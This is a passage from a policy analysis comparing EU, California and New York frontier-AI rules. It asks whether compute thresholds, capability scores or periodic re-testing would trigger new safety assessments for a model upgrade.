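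That question would not have arisen for either Sonnet, because both were almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Even if SB 53 had been in force in 2024, Anthropic could have released the October model without a transparency report. In *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature found that models behind the frontier may also pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may be needed. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and can recommend changes, according to the National Law Review.

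New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and nearly the same wording. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the act does not cover companies that only use or build on other developers' models. Unlike the Californian law, the RAISE Act creates an office that can issue detailed rules, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. That office could perhaps clarify when a modification is substantial.

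The table applies each rule as it stands in December 2026 to an upgrade like the October one, assuming that both versions share a base model and that the upgrade added 3% to the training compute.

| Rule | What sets off a new duty | Would this upgrade? |
|---|---|---|
| EU notification | A new pretrained model above 10^25, or an old one that crosses it | No |
| EU rule for other companies | A significant change, normally measured as a third of the original compute | Not by compute |
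| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | A material change in ability, tools or use; otherwise six months for top models | Very probably |
| California's SB 53 | A "substantially modified" model above 10^26 | No, because it is too small |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | No, because it is too small |

### Compute, capability or the calendar

Supporters of compute thresholds can defend them without claiming that the number of training operations measures danger. A regulator can check a developer's reported compute against its chips and bills, and the developer can't lower that figure by testing its model half-heartedly. A threshold also spares thousands of small developers from expensive evaluations. As a first filter, it only has to identify the models that deserve a closer look, and other rules can deal with upgrades.

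That defence works only if the threshold is set at the right level. The EU threshold would probably have covered the June model, and the Code would then have required a new assessment in October. The American threshold would have covered neither version, so the reference to substantial modifications would never have applied.

A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that better methods were cutting the compute needed for a given ability about fourfold a year. At that rate, developers could match a model that took 3.6 × 10^25 operations with about 2.3 × 10^24 two years later, well below the EU threshold. Meanwhile, bigger budgets push more models above it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, developers will have released between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 operations, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26.

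The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk rules. They warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon cover far more than the most advanced models, and asked the Commission to raise it or consider measures of ability. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* also examines thresholds set relative to the largest training run at the time. These would keep the number of covered models more manageable, but would be no better at detecting an upgrade that used little compute.

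If a law required a new assessment whenever a model's score rose by ten percentage points, whether it covered this upgrade would depend on the test lawmakers chose. The October model would have qualified on SWE-bench Verified, where it gained 15.6 points, but not on the UK institute's software tasks, where it gained two, or on the US institute's cybersecurity challenges, where it gained about one. Developers also influence scores through scaffolds and elicitation.

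Lawmakers can reduce these problems by requiring several tests and outside evaluators. The Code also requires developers to match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model. But such testing takes time and expertise, and while its results are more informative than a compute estimate, they are available only after training.

Re-testing models on a fixed schedule can detect improvements that involve no training. The October model's OSWorld score rose by seven points with only a better prompt and more steps. This gain added nothing to the count of training operations, and a rule that applied only to new releases would not have required a new test. A re-test every six months might detect such a gain.

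The objection to a fixed schedule is that its dates have no connection to risk. Safety staff may have to write reports on a model that has not changed, while a much stronger version can come out the week after a review. The Code waives the six-monthly update for unchanged models, and it requires a new assessment before the release of any deliberate material change, even if the last assessment was recent.
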